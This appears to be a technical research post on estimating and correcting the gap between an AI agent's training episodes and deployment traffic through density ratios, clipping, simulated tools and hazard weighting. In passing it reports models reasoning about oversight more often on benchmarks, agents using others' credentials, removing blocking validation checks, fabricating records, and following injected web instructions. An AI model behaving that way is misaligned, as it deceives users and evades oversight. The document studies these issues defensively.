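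An agent's own training environments and its deployment traffic are probably harder to separate, for three reasons. First, the real conversations included no traffic from OpenAI's coding agent, so part of the difference between a SWE-Bench transcript and a typical chat is that one is an agentic coding task. A comparison with real coding sessions would be fairer. Second, the detector used whole transcripts, including what happened after the context. Third, some developers train inside the real product software, which removes many of the cues. In EvalDetectBench, where coding sessions made up part of the real data, the AUROC was 0.76 to 0.89.

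Still, a domain classifier with the full text seems likely to separate most training mixes from deployment very well, though nobody appears to have published a measurement. Williams and colleagues only prompted a model to classify transcripts, whereas a domain classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples and can pick up cues that nobody thought to ask about. The same model also wrote both sets of transcripts in their test, so the detector couldn't use differences between an old agent and a new one. Many training tasks share the layout of coding benchmarks, which a classifier could learn to recognize.

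The detector flagged simulated deployment conversations about as often as real ones, even though the model wrote the final replies in the simulation in a test pipeline. The difference between evaluations and real use therefore probably lies in the prompts and tasks rather than in a general trace of artificial generation.

### Is it the format or the situation?

A developer can't tell from a high AUROC whether training lacks a situation or merely presents it differently. In a second experiment, Williams and colleagues compared real coding sessions by OpenAI employees with versions in which a language model simulated the tools. Both versions continued from the same earlier conversation, so the task was identical. With a basic simulator, a judge asked to pick the real version chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had the original session, the matching code, a database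 of past tool responses and read-only network access, the judge chose the simulated version 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance, so the separation had come entirely from how the tools responded.

To distinguish format from situation, the developer has to change the contexts themselves. Changing only the encoding won't work because, as *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) notes, any one-to-one transformation of the features leaves the density ratio unchanged. For example, the developer can take deployment records with an η near 1, rewrite them in the training format and see whether η falls to its neutral value, which is 0.8 in the coding example. The developer should also run the agent on both versions of each record and search the training environments for the same kind of task.

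| What the developer finds | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| η falls to about 0.8, and the agent behaves the same way in both versions | Training covers the situation in a different format |
| η falls to about 0.8, but the agent behaves differently | The format affects behavior, so the two versions are different situations for the agent |
| η stays near 1, and no training task involves the same permissions, data and consequences | Training lacks the situation |

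The metagaming figures suggest that format often affects behavior. GPT-5.2 reasoned about oversight in 29% of SWE-Bench transcripts, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. A monitor rated the average effect of such reasoning on the model's decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100, at 9.47 for SWE-Bench and 0.08 for real use. If so, hiding a test-like format from the classifier would make the overlap look greater without correcting the weighted failure rate.

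The search for missing situations should cover the environments' definitions as well as a sample of episodes. If a random sample of 10,000 training contexts contains no deletions without a backup, such deletions could still make up as much as 0.03% of training. If they make up 0.1% of deployment, the deployment-to-training ratio is at least 3 and could be infinite. Reading the code that generates the tasks often shows whether they can occur in training at all.

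## What can be done when overlap is poor?

A developer who finds poor overlap can limit the largest weights, which reduces noise but adds bias. Estimating the ratio more accurately helps only if the classifier caused the problem. If training hardly contains some deployment situations, the developer needs to collect new episodes that cover them or make a narrower claim.

### Limiting the largest weights

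There are three common ways to limit a weight:

clipping at a cap c: min(r, c)

flattening: r^τ, with τ between 0 and 1

relative density ratio: p_deploy / (α · p_deploy + (1 − α) · p_train) = r / (α · r + 1 − α)

Shimodaira proposed flattening, which raises the ratio to a power τ, where τ = 1 keeps the full ratio and τ = 0 removes the weights. Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues proposed the relative ratio in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* (2011). It divides the deployment density by a blend of the deployment and training densities, with α as deployment's share of the blend. The denominator is at least α · p_deploy, so the ratio can't exceed 1/α.

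Suppose dependency upgrades make up 20% of a coding agent's deployment traffic but only 0.1% of its training mix. Out of 10,000 training episodes, 10 are upgrades with a weight of 200 each, and the rest have a weight of about 0.8 each. The agent fails on 30% of upgrades and 3% of everything else, so its true failure rate in deployment is 8.4%. In the table, each set of weights is divided by its total before averaging.

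| Treatment | Weight of one upgrade | Upgrades' share of weighted data | Effective sample size | Predicted failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No weights | 1 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 3.0% |
| Full ratio | 200 | 20% | 246 | 8.4% |
| Clipping, c = 100 | 100 | 11.1% | 760 | 6.0% |
| Clipping, c = 20 | 20 | 2.4% | 6,460 | 3.7% |
| Flattening, τ = 0.5 | 14.1 | 1.6% | 8,250 | 3.4% |
| Relative ratio, α = 0.01 | 66.9 | 7.7% | 1,470 | 5.1% |
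| Relative ratio, α = 0.1 | 9.6 | 1.2% | 8,990 | 3.3% |

Most of these predictions are worse than the one from the full ratio, despite their larger effective sample sizes. With only ten upgrades, the full ratio gives a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points. A cap of 20 removes nearly all of that noise but makes the prediction 4.7 points too low. A cap of 100 gives a bias of 2.4 points and a standard error of 1.6, which combine to about the same total error as no cap.

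For clipping, the developer can measure how much of deployment the cap discards. If f(x) is the failure rate in context x, a plain average of the clipped weights times f falls short of the true rate by

E_train[ max(r − c, 0) · f ]

Without f, the same expression gives the share of deployment traffic that the cap removes. If the weights are accurate and the training data covers every situation that occurs in deployment, that share is one minus the mean clipped weight. In the example, a cap of 20 lowers the mean weight from 1 to 0.82, so the average leaves out 18% of deployment traffic.

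The relative ratio is less sensitive than the ordinary ratio to classifier errors when the output is near 1. If deployment records supply a share α of the total weight in the classifier's log loss, the correct output is η = α · r_α, where r_α is the relative ratio. The developer can therefore divide η by α and never compute the odds. With α = 0.1, an upgrade should have an η of 0.957 and a relative weight of 9.57. If the classifier gives 0.98 instead, the relative weight rises by only 2%, while the ordinary ratio more than doubles. As Yamada and colleagues point out, flattening doesn't have this protection, because it starts from an estimate of the ordinary ratio.

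The comparison task was to recognise what a person is doing from the motion sensor of an iPod touch. The training data came from 20 people, and the model had to work for a new person. Each example had five numerical features. The table shows average accuracy over 100 runs.

| Task | No weights | Full ratio | Flattening, τ = 0.5 | Relative ratio, α = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walking or running | 80.3% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 88.9% |
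| Walking or cycling | 88.0% | 85.4% | 86.7% | 89.2% |
| Walking or taking a train | 98.5% | 98.3% | 98.9% | 99.2% |

The relative ratio's lead over the other weights is small compared with the variation between runs. The cycling result matters more, because the full ratio did worse there than no weights and the relative ratio did not. The data are low-dimensional and α = 0.5 caps the weights at 2, so the test provides little evidence about situations that are 200 times as common in deployment as in training.

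### Clipped weights in an advertising system

In *Beyond IPS*, Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) used a domain classifier and clipped weights at Meta to predict how well a new ad-ranking model would do before showing users the ads it chose. Their logs contained only clicks on ads the current ranking model had chosen. They trained a second model to predict clicks, then applied it to the ads each candidate ranking model would have chosen for the same users.

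The click predictor is least reliable for ads that the current ranking model rarely shows, so Malmir and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which ranking model had chosen an ad. They converted its probabilities into density ratios between the two models' choices, averaged these over the candidates, clipped them and used them to weight the click predictor's training data. Their work did not involve agents or training environments.

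In 350 simulated trials, the benefit of weighting depended on overlap. When the effective sample size was below 40% of the data, weighting cut the average error in a candidate's predicted value from 7.2% to 2.7% and raised the rate of picking the best candidate from 67% to 81%. When the effective sample size was at least 70%, weighting raised the error slightly, from 1.6% to 1.9%. On real traffic with five candidates and a cap of 20, weighting cut the error from 14.1% to 11.6%. It also picked the best candidate in 40% of the 50 subsamples instead of 36%, but the top two candidates were so close that their order flipped in 24 of them.

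Capping the weights at 10, 20 or 100 gave errors within about half a percentage point of one another at every level of overlap. A cap of 1, which removes all upweighting, was about as bad as no weights at low overlap but the best choice when overlap was nearly complete. However, even the hardest simulated trials had a target effective sample size of 25%, far above the 0.012% for two Gaussians three standard deviations apart, so the exact cap may still matter when overlap is very poor.

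Weighting the logged clicks directly, without a click predictor, did much worse. At low overlap its error was 7.6%. The best method combined the two, and it carries over to agents. The developer trains a model f̂(x) to predict failure from the context and estimates the deployment failure rate as

(average of f̂ over deployment contexts) + (average of w · (f − f̂) over training episodes)

The second term corrects the predictor's mistakes. Statisticians call this estimate doubly robust, because it is right in large samples if either the predictor or the weights are right. Malmir and colleagues got an error of 1.7% with it at low overlap. Clipping also biases this estimate less, since the cap discards only part of the correction. If f̂ gives 25% for upgrades instead of the true 30%, and is right about everything else, a cap of 20 makes the estimate 0.9 points too low, compared with 5.4 points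 too low for a plain average.

Malmir and colleagues monitored effective sample size to detect poor overlap, then tested when this check fails. They hid all the ad features from the classifier, so it could no longer tell the ranking models apart. The effective sample size rose from 59% to 100% of the data, although the true overlap hadn't changed.

They also propose a rule for when to run a live experiment. For each candidate, they calculate the share of its choices that the current model would almost never make, and they accept the offline result only if twice the largest such share is below the acceptable loss. The rule is very cautious. In the low-overlap trials this share averaged 43%, which would allow for a loss of 0.86 clicks per ad shown, but the average loss was 0.0014. For agents, the equivalent share is the fraction of deployment records whose estimated ratio is above some limit,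 and it still seems worth tracking.

### Crossing the gap in small steps

Sometimes training does contain the situations, but the density chasm makes the classifier's ratios unreliable. Rhodes and colleagues respond by building a chain of intermediate distributions between the two samples and estimating the ratio one link at a time. With p_0 for deployment, p_m for training and the intermediate distributions between them,

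r(x) = [p_0(x) / p_1(x)] · [p_1(x) / p_2(x)] · … · [p_(m−1)(x) / p_m(x)]

Every density except the first and last cancels, and for this reason they call the method telescoping. The intermediate samples are mixtures of real ones, with a mixing rule that *Density Ratio Estimation via Sampling along Generalized Geodesics on Statistical Manifolds* (2024) sets out. For agent contexts, the algorithm would be:

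1. Convert the contexts to embeddings and pair each deployment embedding x_d with a random training embedding x_t.
2. Choose coefficients a_0 = 0 < a_1 < … < a_m = 1.
3. For each k, mix every pair into x_k = √(1 − a_k²) · x_d + a_k · x_t. This gives pure deployment at k = 0 and pure training at k = m.
4. Train a classifier to tell each sample from the next one in the chain, and convert its odds into a ratio.
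5. For each training context, multiply the ratios from all the classifiers.

If the earlier pair of Gaussians with variance 1 now has mean 3 in deployment and mean 0 in training, coefficients of 0.745 and 0.943 produce intermediate distributions with means of 2 and 1. Each classifier then separates two Gaussians whose means are only one unit apart, and the highest possible AUROC is 0.76. At x = 3, the three correct ratios are 1.65, 4.48 and 12.2, which multiply to 90, the correct value of r.

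Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, note that errors in the parts compound when a ratio is split this way. If each of ten classifiers gives a ratio 10% too high, the product is 2.6 times the true value. Another problem is that the training contexts with the largest weights have x above 3, where only about 1% of the data for the last classifier (means 1 and 0) falls. A flexible classifier could be badly wrong there.

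Multinomial classification avoids some of this by training one classifier on all the samples at once, including the intermediate ones. The classifier predicts which sample a context came from. The estimated density ratio is its probability for deployment divided by its probability for training, corrected for sample sizes. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* proposes this method for distributions that are far apart.

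The chain can also become continuous. Let t run from 0 at training to 1 at deployment, with a density p_t at every point between. *Density Ratio Estimation via Infinitesimal Classification* (2021) trains a model to estimate how fast log p_t(x) changes with t, then adds up the changes:

log r(x) = ∫₀¹ (∂/∂t) log p_t(x) dt

In the Gaussian example, with the mean moving steadily from 0 to 3, the log density changes at the rate 3(x − 3t). Integrating this over t from 0 to 1 gives 3x − 4.5, which is exactly the log of the true ratio. The method needs one model instead of a separate classifier for each link. On artificial two-dimensional data, telescoping improved as the chain got longer, and the continuous version did even better. Two-dimensional Gaussians are very different from embeddings of coding sessions, so this is weak evidence for agents.

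Another idea is to first learn better features by passing both samples through an invertible neural network. This may make the ratio easier for a simple classifier to fit, but bringing the two distributions closer together requires coarser features, which a one-to-one transformation can't produce.

None of these methods changes the data being weighted. In the Gaussian example, the effective sample size stays at about 1.2 out of 10,000 even when every ratio is exact.

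### Narrowing the claim

The developer can estimate the failure rate only for the part of deployment that training covers well and bound it for the rest, as with new uses after release.

If the developer leaves out the upgrades, the 3% failure rate applies to only 80% of deployment. The overall rate is then between 2.4%, if the agent never fails on upgrades, and 22.4%, if it always does. This range is wide, but it contains the true rate of 8.4%, which none of the limited weights in the table produced.

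Chen and colleagues warn against confusing situations that are rare in training with situations that are missing from it. When a situation is missing, clipping can stabilize the estimate, but the data still can't determine the true value. Treating a rare situation as missing throws away information. For example, if the agent failed on three of the ten upgrades, the 95% interval for its failure rate on upgrades runs from about 7% to 65%, which puts the overall rate between about 4% and 15%. A developer who also assumes that similar contexts have similar failure rates can bound the rate even for missing situations. Chen and colleagues cite a method that computes the tightest such bounds.

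Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu (2023), in *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, put weights on both samples:

training weight = min(r, C)

deployment weight = min(C / r, 1)

The two weighted distributions are identical, because each training density times its weight equals the deployment density times its own. This holds even if each side contains situations that the other lacks, since those get a weight of 0. The training weight is the ordinary clipped weight, so a clipped average is exact for a modified version of deployment in which situations underrepresented in training count for less. With C = 20, an upgrade has a deployment weight of 0.1, so the clipped average describes traffic with a tenth as many upgrades for the same number of other tasks.

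Segovia-Martín and colleagues use the deployment weight to train classifiers that are less confident where training data are thin. As the weight approaches zero, the predicted probabilities become equal across all labels. They prove error bounds with a larger effective sample size than ordinary weighting allows, and report better classification on artificial and real data. A coding agent has no fixed list of labels, so the nearest equivalent might be to ask for confirmation more often in contexts with a small deployment weight, but the researchers didn't test this.

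### Building episodes from deployment contexts

The most direct remedy is to run the agent on contexts taken from deployment records. If a share α of all episodes starts from a random sample of these contexts, the new mix has density α · p_deploy + (1 − α) · p_train. The correct density ratio for this mix is the relative ratio from earlier, which introduces no bias because its denominator is now the density of the data the developer has. No weight can exceed 1/α, and in a large sample the effective sample size is at least about α times the number of episodes.

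In the upgrade example, the developer could replace 1,000 of the 10,000 training episodes with episodes from deployment contexts. The data would then contain about 209 upgrades instead of ten, and each upgrade would have a weight of 9.6. The effective sample size would rise from 246 to about 3,900, and the estimate would stay centred on 8.4%.

This only works if the episodes unfold as they would in real use, which is hard to arrange for agents. The agent's tools depend on files, services and accounts that may have changed since the session. An untested agent also can't safely act on live systems, because it could cause the harm the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues addressed both problems with the simulated tools described earlier, drawing on about 120,000 internal coding sessions.

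GPT-5.4 produced the original sessions, and GPT-5.5 then acted as the agent. A discriminator tried to pick the real continuation over the simulated one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the simulator's four aids and 49.5% of the time with them. Each aid the team tested helped on its own, and the benefits added up. The matching code lets the simulator run many commands for real. The original session lets it return the original result for an identical command and reproduce temporary failures, which often lead agents to misbehave. The session helps less when the new agent takes a very different path from the old one, which is likely when the new agent is much more capable.

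In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) started from invented scenarios instead. They used Petri, an auditing tool in which one model makes up a situation and plays the user and the tools while another model, the target, responds. They compared audits, rather than training environments, with deployment. They measured how often the target, shown an audit transcript and a real one, judged the audit to be the more realistic.

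One of their methods runs the target inside a real coding product, such as Claude Code, so that its system prompt and tool definitions match those in use. On coding scenarios, this raised the audits' win rate from 9% to 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The other method has the target criticise each of the auditor's messages before it is sent, then picks the most realistic of several revised versions. On a broader set of scenarios, this raised the win rate from 10% to 26% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 2% to 7% for Opus 4.8. On coding scenarios, using both methods worked better than using either alone.

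Revising for realism also tended to remove what the audit was meant to test. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that audits matched their instructions less closely as they became more realistic. The effect was strongest with GPT-5.5, which mentioned the audit's specific goal in only about 9% of its criticisms. A developer who revises hazardous training environments in this way should check that the hazard remains.

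The two sets of win rates come from different tests, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, the gap between 49.5% and figures mostly below 30% fits the idea that continuing a real session convincingly is easier than inventing one.

### Why fooling a discriminator is not the same as overlap

A win rate of 50% would prove that the real and simulated data have the same distribution only if the discriminator were the best possible. Williams and colleagues used a prompted language model, which can miss cues that a trained classifier would find, but they strengthened it over eight rounds, alternating between improving its prompt and the simulator's.

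The test also doesn't measure how common each situation is. Williams and colleagues' discriminator compared two continuations of the same session, so the contexts matched by design. A developer could simulate one session perfectly 10,000 times and get a win rate of 50% without covering any other situation.

An average can also hide rare errors. If the simulator wrongly reports that a deletion succeeded in one session out of 1,000, and the discriminator always detects the error, the win rate falls by only 0.05 percentage points, even though that session may be the one that matters for safety.

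Small errors also build up over a long episode. Chen and colleagues show that if the steps are independent and identically distributed, the mean square of the whole episode's ratio is the one-step mean square raised to the power of the number of steps. Suppose the environment ratio for a single tool response has a mean square of 1.05, which is close to perfect realism. Over 100 steps this becomes about 131, so weighting 10,000 simulated episodes to correct them leaves an effective sample size of about 76. Fixing the simulator is therefore better than weighting its output.

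Comparing an agent's behavior in simulated and real sessions gives stronger evidence than a win rate. Williams and colleagues used simulated tools to run GPT-5.4 on its own past sessions, and it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real sessions. This directly tests whether the simulation changes what the agent does, but only for kinds of misbehavior common enough to measure.

### From diagnosis to remedy

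The order of the checks matters because a remedy for noisy weights can hide the fact that a situation in the deployment traffic never occurs in training. The numerical limits below are reasonable starting points, not established standards.

1. Use the rewriting test described earlier to find out whether the classifier is reacting to format. If it is, and the agent behaves the same way in both formats, remove the format from the features and refit. If the agent behaves differently, change the environments.

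2. For deployment contexts that still have an η near 1, search the code of the training environments for the same kind of task. If no environment can produce it, build episodes from deployment contexts. Until those exist, report the share of traffic that training doesn't cover and the resulting range for the failure rate.

3. If training does contain the situations, estimate the ratios with a second method. Where the two disagree by more than a factor of two on heavily weighted episodes, try telescoping or multinomial classification.

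4. Compare the effective sample size with the precision that the decision needs. For a failure rate near 3%, a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 1,160 effective episodes. If there are enough, use the weights without a cap.

5. If there are too few, clip at 10, 20 and 100. Accept a cap if the three answers agree and the cap removes less than 5% of deployment. Otherwise, add episodes of the kinds with the largest weights, or limit the claim to the region that training covers.

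6. For a hazard, repeat steps 2 to 5 on the episodes that contain it. Twenty destructive commands in training are too few to measure how often the agent destroys data, even if the effective sample size for the whole training mix is 7,000.

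## Do the weights change what the agent learns?

Importance weights reliably correct a measured failure rate, but their effect on training is less certain. The weights matter most when training stops early or when the agent can't do well in every situation at once. If the developer weights hazardous situations only by how often they occur, the agent learns almost nothing from them.

### Sampling or scaling the loss

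A developer can use the weight to decide how often the training software draws a context, or can multiply the context's loss by it. Let q(c) be the probability of drawing context c, w(c) the factor on its loss and g(c) the average update from the agent's attempts at it. The expected update is then

Σ q(c) · w(c) · g(c)

and only the product q · w matters. Drawing contexts from the training mix with w = r gives the same expected update as drawing them from deployment traffic with w = 1. Doing both by mistake applies the ratio twice. In the coding example, potentially destructive commands would then get a weight of 0.005², or 0.000025.

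The better choice depends on the size of the weight. Scaling the loss by a tiny factor wastes computation, because the agent still has to run every episode. Scaling it by a large factor makes training unstable. A dependency upgrade with a weight of 200 produces an update 200 times its normal size, and most training software shrinks very large updates, which removes much of the weight's effect. Drawing upgrades 200 times as often spreads their influence over many updates. In ordinary supervised learning this would repeat the same examples, but a reinforcement learning agent makes a new attempt each time. It can still memorise solutions if training contains only ten upgrade tasks.

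In PPO, the weight on the loss must stay outside the ratio of the new policy to the old one. PPO stops reinforcing a successful action once that ratio passes a limit, often 1.2. If a weight of 1.5 were multiplied into the ratio, the result would be above the limit from the start, and the agent would learn nothing from its successes on routine edits.

### Why scaling the rewards does nothing in GRPO

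Multiplying a task's rewards by its weight looks like a simpler option, but it has no effect in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models. GRPO has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt with the group. The advantage of attempt i, which sets how strongly the update encourages or discourages it, is

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / sd(R)

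where R_i is the attempt's reward and sd is the standard deviation over the group. If the developer multiplies every reward in the group by a positive number k, the advantage becomes

(k · R_i − k · mean(R)) / (k · sd(R)) = A_i

For example, four attempts with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Multiplying the rewards by 1,000 gives the same advantages, apart from a slight difference because software usually adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. The developer therefore has to multiply A_i by the weight after the division, or change how often the task comes up.

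A large penalty for one particular outcome still changes the advantages after the division, but it has a side effect. Suppose one attempt completes the task and earns 1, another fails harmlessly and earns 0, and a third destroys data and earns −1,000. Their advantages are about 0.708, 0.706 and −1.414. From this group, the agent learns to avoid destroying data but learns almost no preference for completing the task over failing harmlessly. Putting the severity in a weight outside the group avoids this problem.

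Dividing by the standard deviation also adds a weight to each task. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the agent succeeds with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)). With large groups, the average update is the gradient of p divided by this standard deviation. In the coding example, the agent succeeds on 98% of routine edits and 70% of destructive-command tasks, so GRPO multiplies their gradients by about 7.1 and 2.2. A developer who wants the update to match the deployment average exactly should subtract the mean but not divide by the standard deviation.

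With groups as small as eight attempts per task, about 85% of routine edits produce eight successes, so their advantages are all zero whatever the weight. Some training software discards such groups and draws replacements. The domain classifier should then learn from every context the software draws, including the ones it later discards. Discarding these groups doesn't change the balance of the update, because they contribute nothing to it. But a ratio based on the surviving groups would treat routine edits as rare in training and give them about six times too much influence relative to destructive commands.

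### Frequency weights undo deliberate oversampling

When the weight r(x) is applied in the right place, it undoes the oversampling of hazards in training, as it does in measurement. The coding agent's 2,000 destructive-command episodes again count as 10, the number it would encounter in 10,000 contexts drawn from deployment.

The weighted version gives the agent a less noisy signal, but the signal is just as weak. Training on deployment samples would produce about 3 failures on destructive commands, with a standard deviation of 1.7. The 2,000 weighted episodes also count as 3 failures, but with a standard deviation of only about 0.1.

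Frequency is the wrong target because failures don't all cost the same. If k(x) is the cost of a failure in context x, relative to a failure on a routine edit, the expected harm in deployment is

E_deploy[k · f] = E_train[r · k · f]

where f is the failure rate. The weight that targets harm is therefore r · k. Suppose that the developer judges a destroyed folder to be 1,000 times as bad as a botched edit.

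| Kind of context | Training episodes | Frequency, r | Severity, k | Weight, r · k | Share of total weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine edit | 6,000 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 45% |
| Network request | 2,000 | 0.495 | 1 | 0.495 | 5% |
| Potentially destructive command | 2,000 | 0.005 | 1,000 | 5 | 50% |

Destructive commands now have a larger share of the influence than the 20% they had without weights. The effective sample size is about 6,240, compared with 7,150 for frequency weights alone, so the extra factor reduces precision only slightly here.

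The developer should store r and k separately rather than only their product. The domain classifier estimates r from data, and somebody can check it against labelled records, but k is a judgement about harm that cannot be settled from logs. If next month's classifier halves r for destructive commands, their weight falls from 5 to 2.5. A reviewer needs both numbers to see that the weight fell because r did, and to ask whether the agent should practise half as much because users now make these requests half as often.

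Keeping r and k separate also prevents two mistakes. The first is using r · k to predict the deployment failure rate, which requires r alone. The second is applying a cap meant to control noise in r after the multiplication instead of before it. If a hazard has r = 0.05 and k = 1,000, its weight is 50, and capping the product at 20 would in effect reduce its severity from 1,000 to 400.

### Should hazards have a frequency weight at all?

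There is a good case for leaving r out of the weights for hazards. A cost factor can offset a small ratio but not a zero, and a hazard that never appears in the deployment sample may well get an estimated ratio near zero. OpenAI acknowledges that some consequential failures may be too rare to appear in routine production traffic, or too serious to risk letting them appear there. It looks for them with auditor agents that change the task and environment and adapt to the model's responses. These audits have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. A search like this can show that a failure is possible, and the developer can then train against it without knowing how common it is.

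The frequency of some hazards also depends on the agent's behavior. If an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in web pages, attackers have a reason to plant more of them. Weighting such attacks by last month's frequency would give the agent less practice at resisting them just because few people had tried them yet.

Finally, a developer who doesn't want to trade hazards against convenience can set a limit instead, such as a failure rate of at most 1% on destructive-command tasks. The training software raises the weight on those tasks while the failure rate is above the limit and lowers it when the rate is safely below. The weight doesn't depend on how often the tasks occur in deployment.

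The main counterargument is that heavy training on hazards can make an agent too cautious on ordinary tasks. An agent that has learned to confirm every deletion may start asking before it removes a blank line. Routine edits make up 90% of deployment, so if the agent asks a needless question in 5% of them, users see one in 4.5% of all sessions. Weighting ordinary tasks by their frequency in deployment counts this annoyance in proportion to how often it occurs.

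The frequency ratio can still be useful inside the hazardous group. Suppose half of the destructive-command tasks in training name the exact folder to delete, compared with one in ten in deployment. The developer can give tasks that name the folder a weight of 0.2 and vague ones a weight of 1.8. The weights average to 1, so the 2,000 episodes still count as 2,000, but the agent practises mostly on the vague requests that real users make. The deployment sample has only 40 destructive commands, so the one-in-ten figure comes from about four records and the weights are rough estimates.

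It seems best to set the total influence of each hazard by its severity or by a limit on failures, and to use frequency for ordinary tasks and for the variations within a hazard.

### Do long-trained networks ignore the weights?

Importance weighting assumes that a larger weight makes the model learn a situation better. Byrd and Lipton (2019) cast doubt on that for deep neural networks. According to Gogolashvili and colleagues' summary, the weights affected a deep classifier early in training, but the effect faded once the network could separate positive from negative examples.

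Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated several of these experiments. In one, Vo trained an image network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, multiplying the loss for one class by various factors, up to 128 in either direction. At first, a larger weight on dogs made the network classify more images as dogs. By about 230 passes through the data, every version classified half of the cat and dog test images as dogs, whatever its weights. The versions' predictions also became similar for images of other things, such as ships, and for random noise.

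A short calculation explains the fading. Let m be the log-odds that the network gives to an example's correct label. When m is large, the log loss is approximately e^(−m), and a weight w changes it to

w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w))

A weight of 128 therefore has about the same effect as lowering m by 4.9. That matters a lot when m is 3. But a network that already labels every training example correctly can keep reducing its loss by making all its outputs larger. Once a typical m reaches 100, a difference of 4.9 hardly affects where the network draws the boundary between the classes.

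This also suggests why regularisation changes the result. An L2 penalty on the network's parameters stops its outputs from growing without limit, so the weights keep some influence. In Vo's cat and dog experiment, as in Byrd and Lipton's, an L2 penalty partly restored the effect of the weights, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not.

The fading depends on whether the model can fit all the training data. Vo also used a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, which no straight line can separate. Logistic regression had to misclassify some points, and after 10,000 passes the weights still determined which ones. A small neural network could separate the crescents completely, and its final predictions didn't depend on the weights.

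Weighting had mixed results when the classes were unequal in size. When one crescent had ten times as many training points as the other, weighting made both models about as accurate as models trained on equal numbers. On the photographs, with up to 16 times as many of one animal as the other, weighting didn't help, with or without an L2 penalty.

These weights depended on an example's label, whereas a density ratio depends on the input. Vo tested covariate shift once, by training the network to distinguish animals from vehicles with different proportions of cats to dogs and of cars to trucks in training and testing. Weighted training, unweighted training and training without any shift all scored about 50.3% on the test images. Guessing would score 50% with two equally common classes, and even training without any shift did no better, so the experiment provides very little evidence about weighting.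 Vo, however, takes the result as a sign that weights do little when the inputs differ in complex ways.

### When does a flexible model need weights?

Gogolashvili and colleagues connect these findings to the older theory about misspecified models. They review several results in which very flexible methods do well under covariate shift without weights. For instance, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each point from similar training points, can learn as fast as any method. But most of those results assume the model can represent the true pattern. In that case, the weights make no difference once there is enough data, as with the quadratic fitted to a quadratic curve earlier.

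Gogolashvili and colleagues' own analysis covers models that are flexible but still wrong, such as one that can only produce smooth curves when the truth has a sudden jump. They study kernel ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of kernels with a penalty on complexity. Such models need the density ratio for the same reason a straight line fitted to a curve does. Without it, they converge to the best approximation for the training mix. They also prove that capping the weights at a well-chosen level can make the fit converge faster than using the exact ratio.

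Xu and colleagues (2021) offered a theoretical explanation of Byrd and Lipton's observation. According to Gogolashvili and colleagues, Xu's group also proved a bound on the error of weighted neural networks that suggests the weights still help somewhat.

Even a large language model can't always choose the right action if the agent lacks information. Suppose a user asks an agent to clean a folder, and the agent can't see whether a backup exists. Count the annoyance of being asked first as 1 unit of harm, and the loss of the only copy as 50. The agent should then ask if the chance that there is no backup exceeds 1 in 50, or 2%. If half of the training folders have no backup, the agent will learn to ask every time. But if only 1% of real folders lack one, going ahead without asking is better on average. More model capacity doesn't fix this, because the best action depends on how often backups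 are missing.

Importance weights can correct it as long as the domain classifier receives the hidden fact as part of the starting state. Severity can also outweigh frequency. If the loss from deleting the only copy is 1,000 instead of 50, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and the agent should ask in both settings.

### What carries over to reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the closest equivalent to separating the training examples is succeeding on every attempt at every task. Every advantage is then zero, so multiplying it by a weight has no effect. Developers rarely let training reach that point, because they replace tasks that become too easy. So much of an agent's training probably resembles the early phase of Byrd and Lipton's experiments, when the weights had a clear effect.

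That makes a weight of 0.005 on hazards more worrying. The agent might eventually learn to handle destructive commands from such tiny updates in a long run with a fixed set of tasks, but probably not in a run that stops early.

The details of the training objective can matter as much as its length. Many developers add a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. Suppose that in some hazardous context the agent either asks for confirmation, with a reward of 1, or goes ahead, with a reward of 0. The reference model does each half of the time. With a Kullback-Leibler penalty of strength β, the best policy for a sufficiently flexible model chooses each action with probability proportional to

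π_ref(a) · exp(R(a) / β)

With β = 1, the agent should ask 73% of the time. If the weight w multiplies both the reward and the penalty, it cancels from the solution, so it affects the course of training but the agent still ends up asking 73% of the time. If w multiplies only the reward, the exponent becomes w · R(a) / β. A weight of 5 then raises the probability of asking to 99.3%, while a weight of 0.005 lowers it to 50.1%, almost the same as before training. A developer should check which terms its software weights, because the weights change the final policy only when they multiply the reward alone.

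Byrd and Lipton's warning applies more directly to preference training, in which a model learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, each with one answer marked as better. Common methods use log loss on the difference between the two answers' scores. A large model trained for long enough could rank every pair correctly, and the effect of weighting the pairs might then fade, as it did with the cats and dogs.

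*Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* (Xie, Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) provides older evidence that ratio-based selection can help a language model learn from text. Its method, DSIR, counts words and word pairs in each document, fits one simple model of these counts to the target text and another to a large raw collection, and divides the two probabilities. It then draws raw documents with probabilities based on that ratio. Models trained on the selected text scored about two percentage points higher on a language-understanding benchmark than models trained on randomly selected text. DSIR estimates the two densities separately instead of using a classifier, which is manageable because word counts are much simpler than full text.

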